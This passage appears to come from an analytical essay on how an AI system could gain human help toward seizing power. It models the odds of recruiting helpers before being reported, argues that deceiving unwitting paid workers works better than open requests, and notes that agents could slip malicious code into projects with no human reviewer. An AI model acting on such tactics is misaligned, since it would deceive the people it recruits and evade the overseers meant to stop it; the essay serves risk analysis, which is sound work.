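Public opinion hardly matters for access, which depends on a few insiders. It matters much more for votes, because people's attachment to AI and trust in it could have a large effect without anyone breaking a law. Albania's government has already made a chatbot called Diella a minister, as Project Liberty notes, though the people who appointed it can presumably dismiss it.

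Any estimate of how many people would help an AI is very rough. The 20,000 people who signed the GPT-4o petition were probably fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's users, and signing a petition is a much smaller step than helping an AI seize power. People who would knowingly do that may therefore be very rare today, although a more persuasive AI might recruit more. Many more people might not resist an AI government that arrived peacefully and seemed to work. A generous guess is the 38% who think AI could decide better than their representatives. Nearly anyone might help unknowingly, by doing a small favour or a paid errand for a stranger.

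An AI that asked openly for help would also risk exposure. Suppose it approaches people one at a time. Each has a chance *h* of helping and a chance *r* of reporting it to someone who can stop it, and otherwise ignores the request. The chance that it finds *n* helpers before anyone reports it is

(h / (h + r))ⁿ

If 1% of people would help the AI and 5% would report it, it has a one in six chance of finding one helper before someone reports it, and about a 0.5% chance of finding three. If it poses as an ordinary customer, and 20% of people accept the job while only 0.1% become suspicious enough to report it, its chance of finding three helpers is over 98%. These rates are guesses, but they show why an AI might prefer people who don't know they are helping it to people who share its aims. Deception works less well when the request itself is suspicious, such as a request to switch off an alarm.

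AI may depend less on people for physical work as robots improve, and paid workers may speed this up. RentAHuman's profile at the investor Y Combinator mentions jobs collecting data for AI and robotics companies, and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. If the data help robots learn to do errands, the workers will have made their own labour less necessary. In Mohseni's terms, this would raise the AI's independence, and people would gain less by withholding their work.

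Robots can't replace a person whose approval the rules require, but a system's owners can remove that requirement. One Useful Thing describes a software project at the company StrongDM in which AI agents write and test the programs, and no human writes or reviews the code. An agent trying to slip malicious code into such a program wouldn't have to invent supporters, because there would be no maintainer to persuade.
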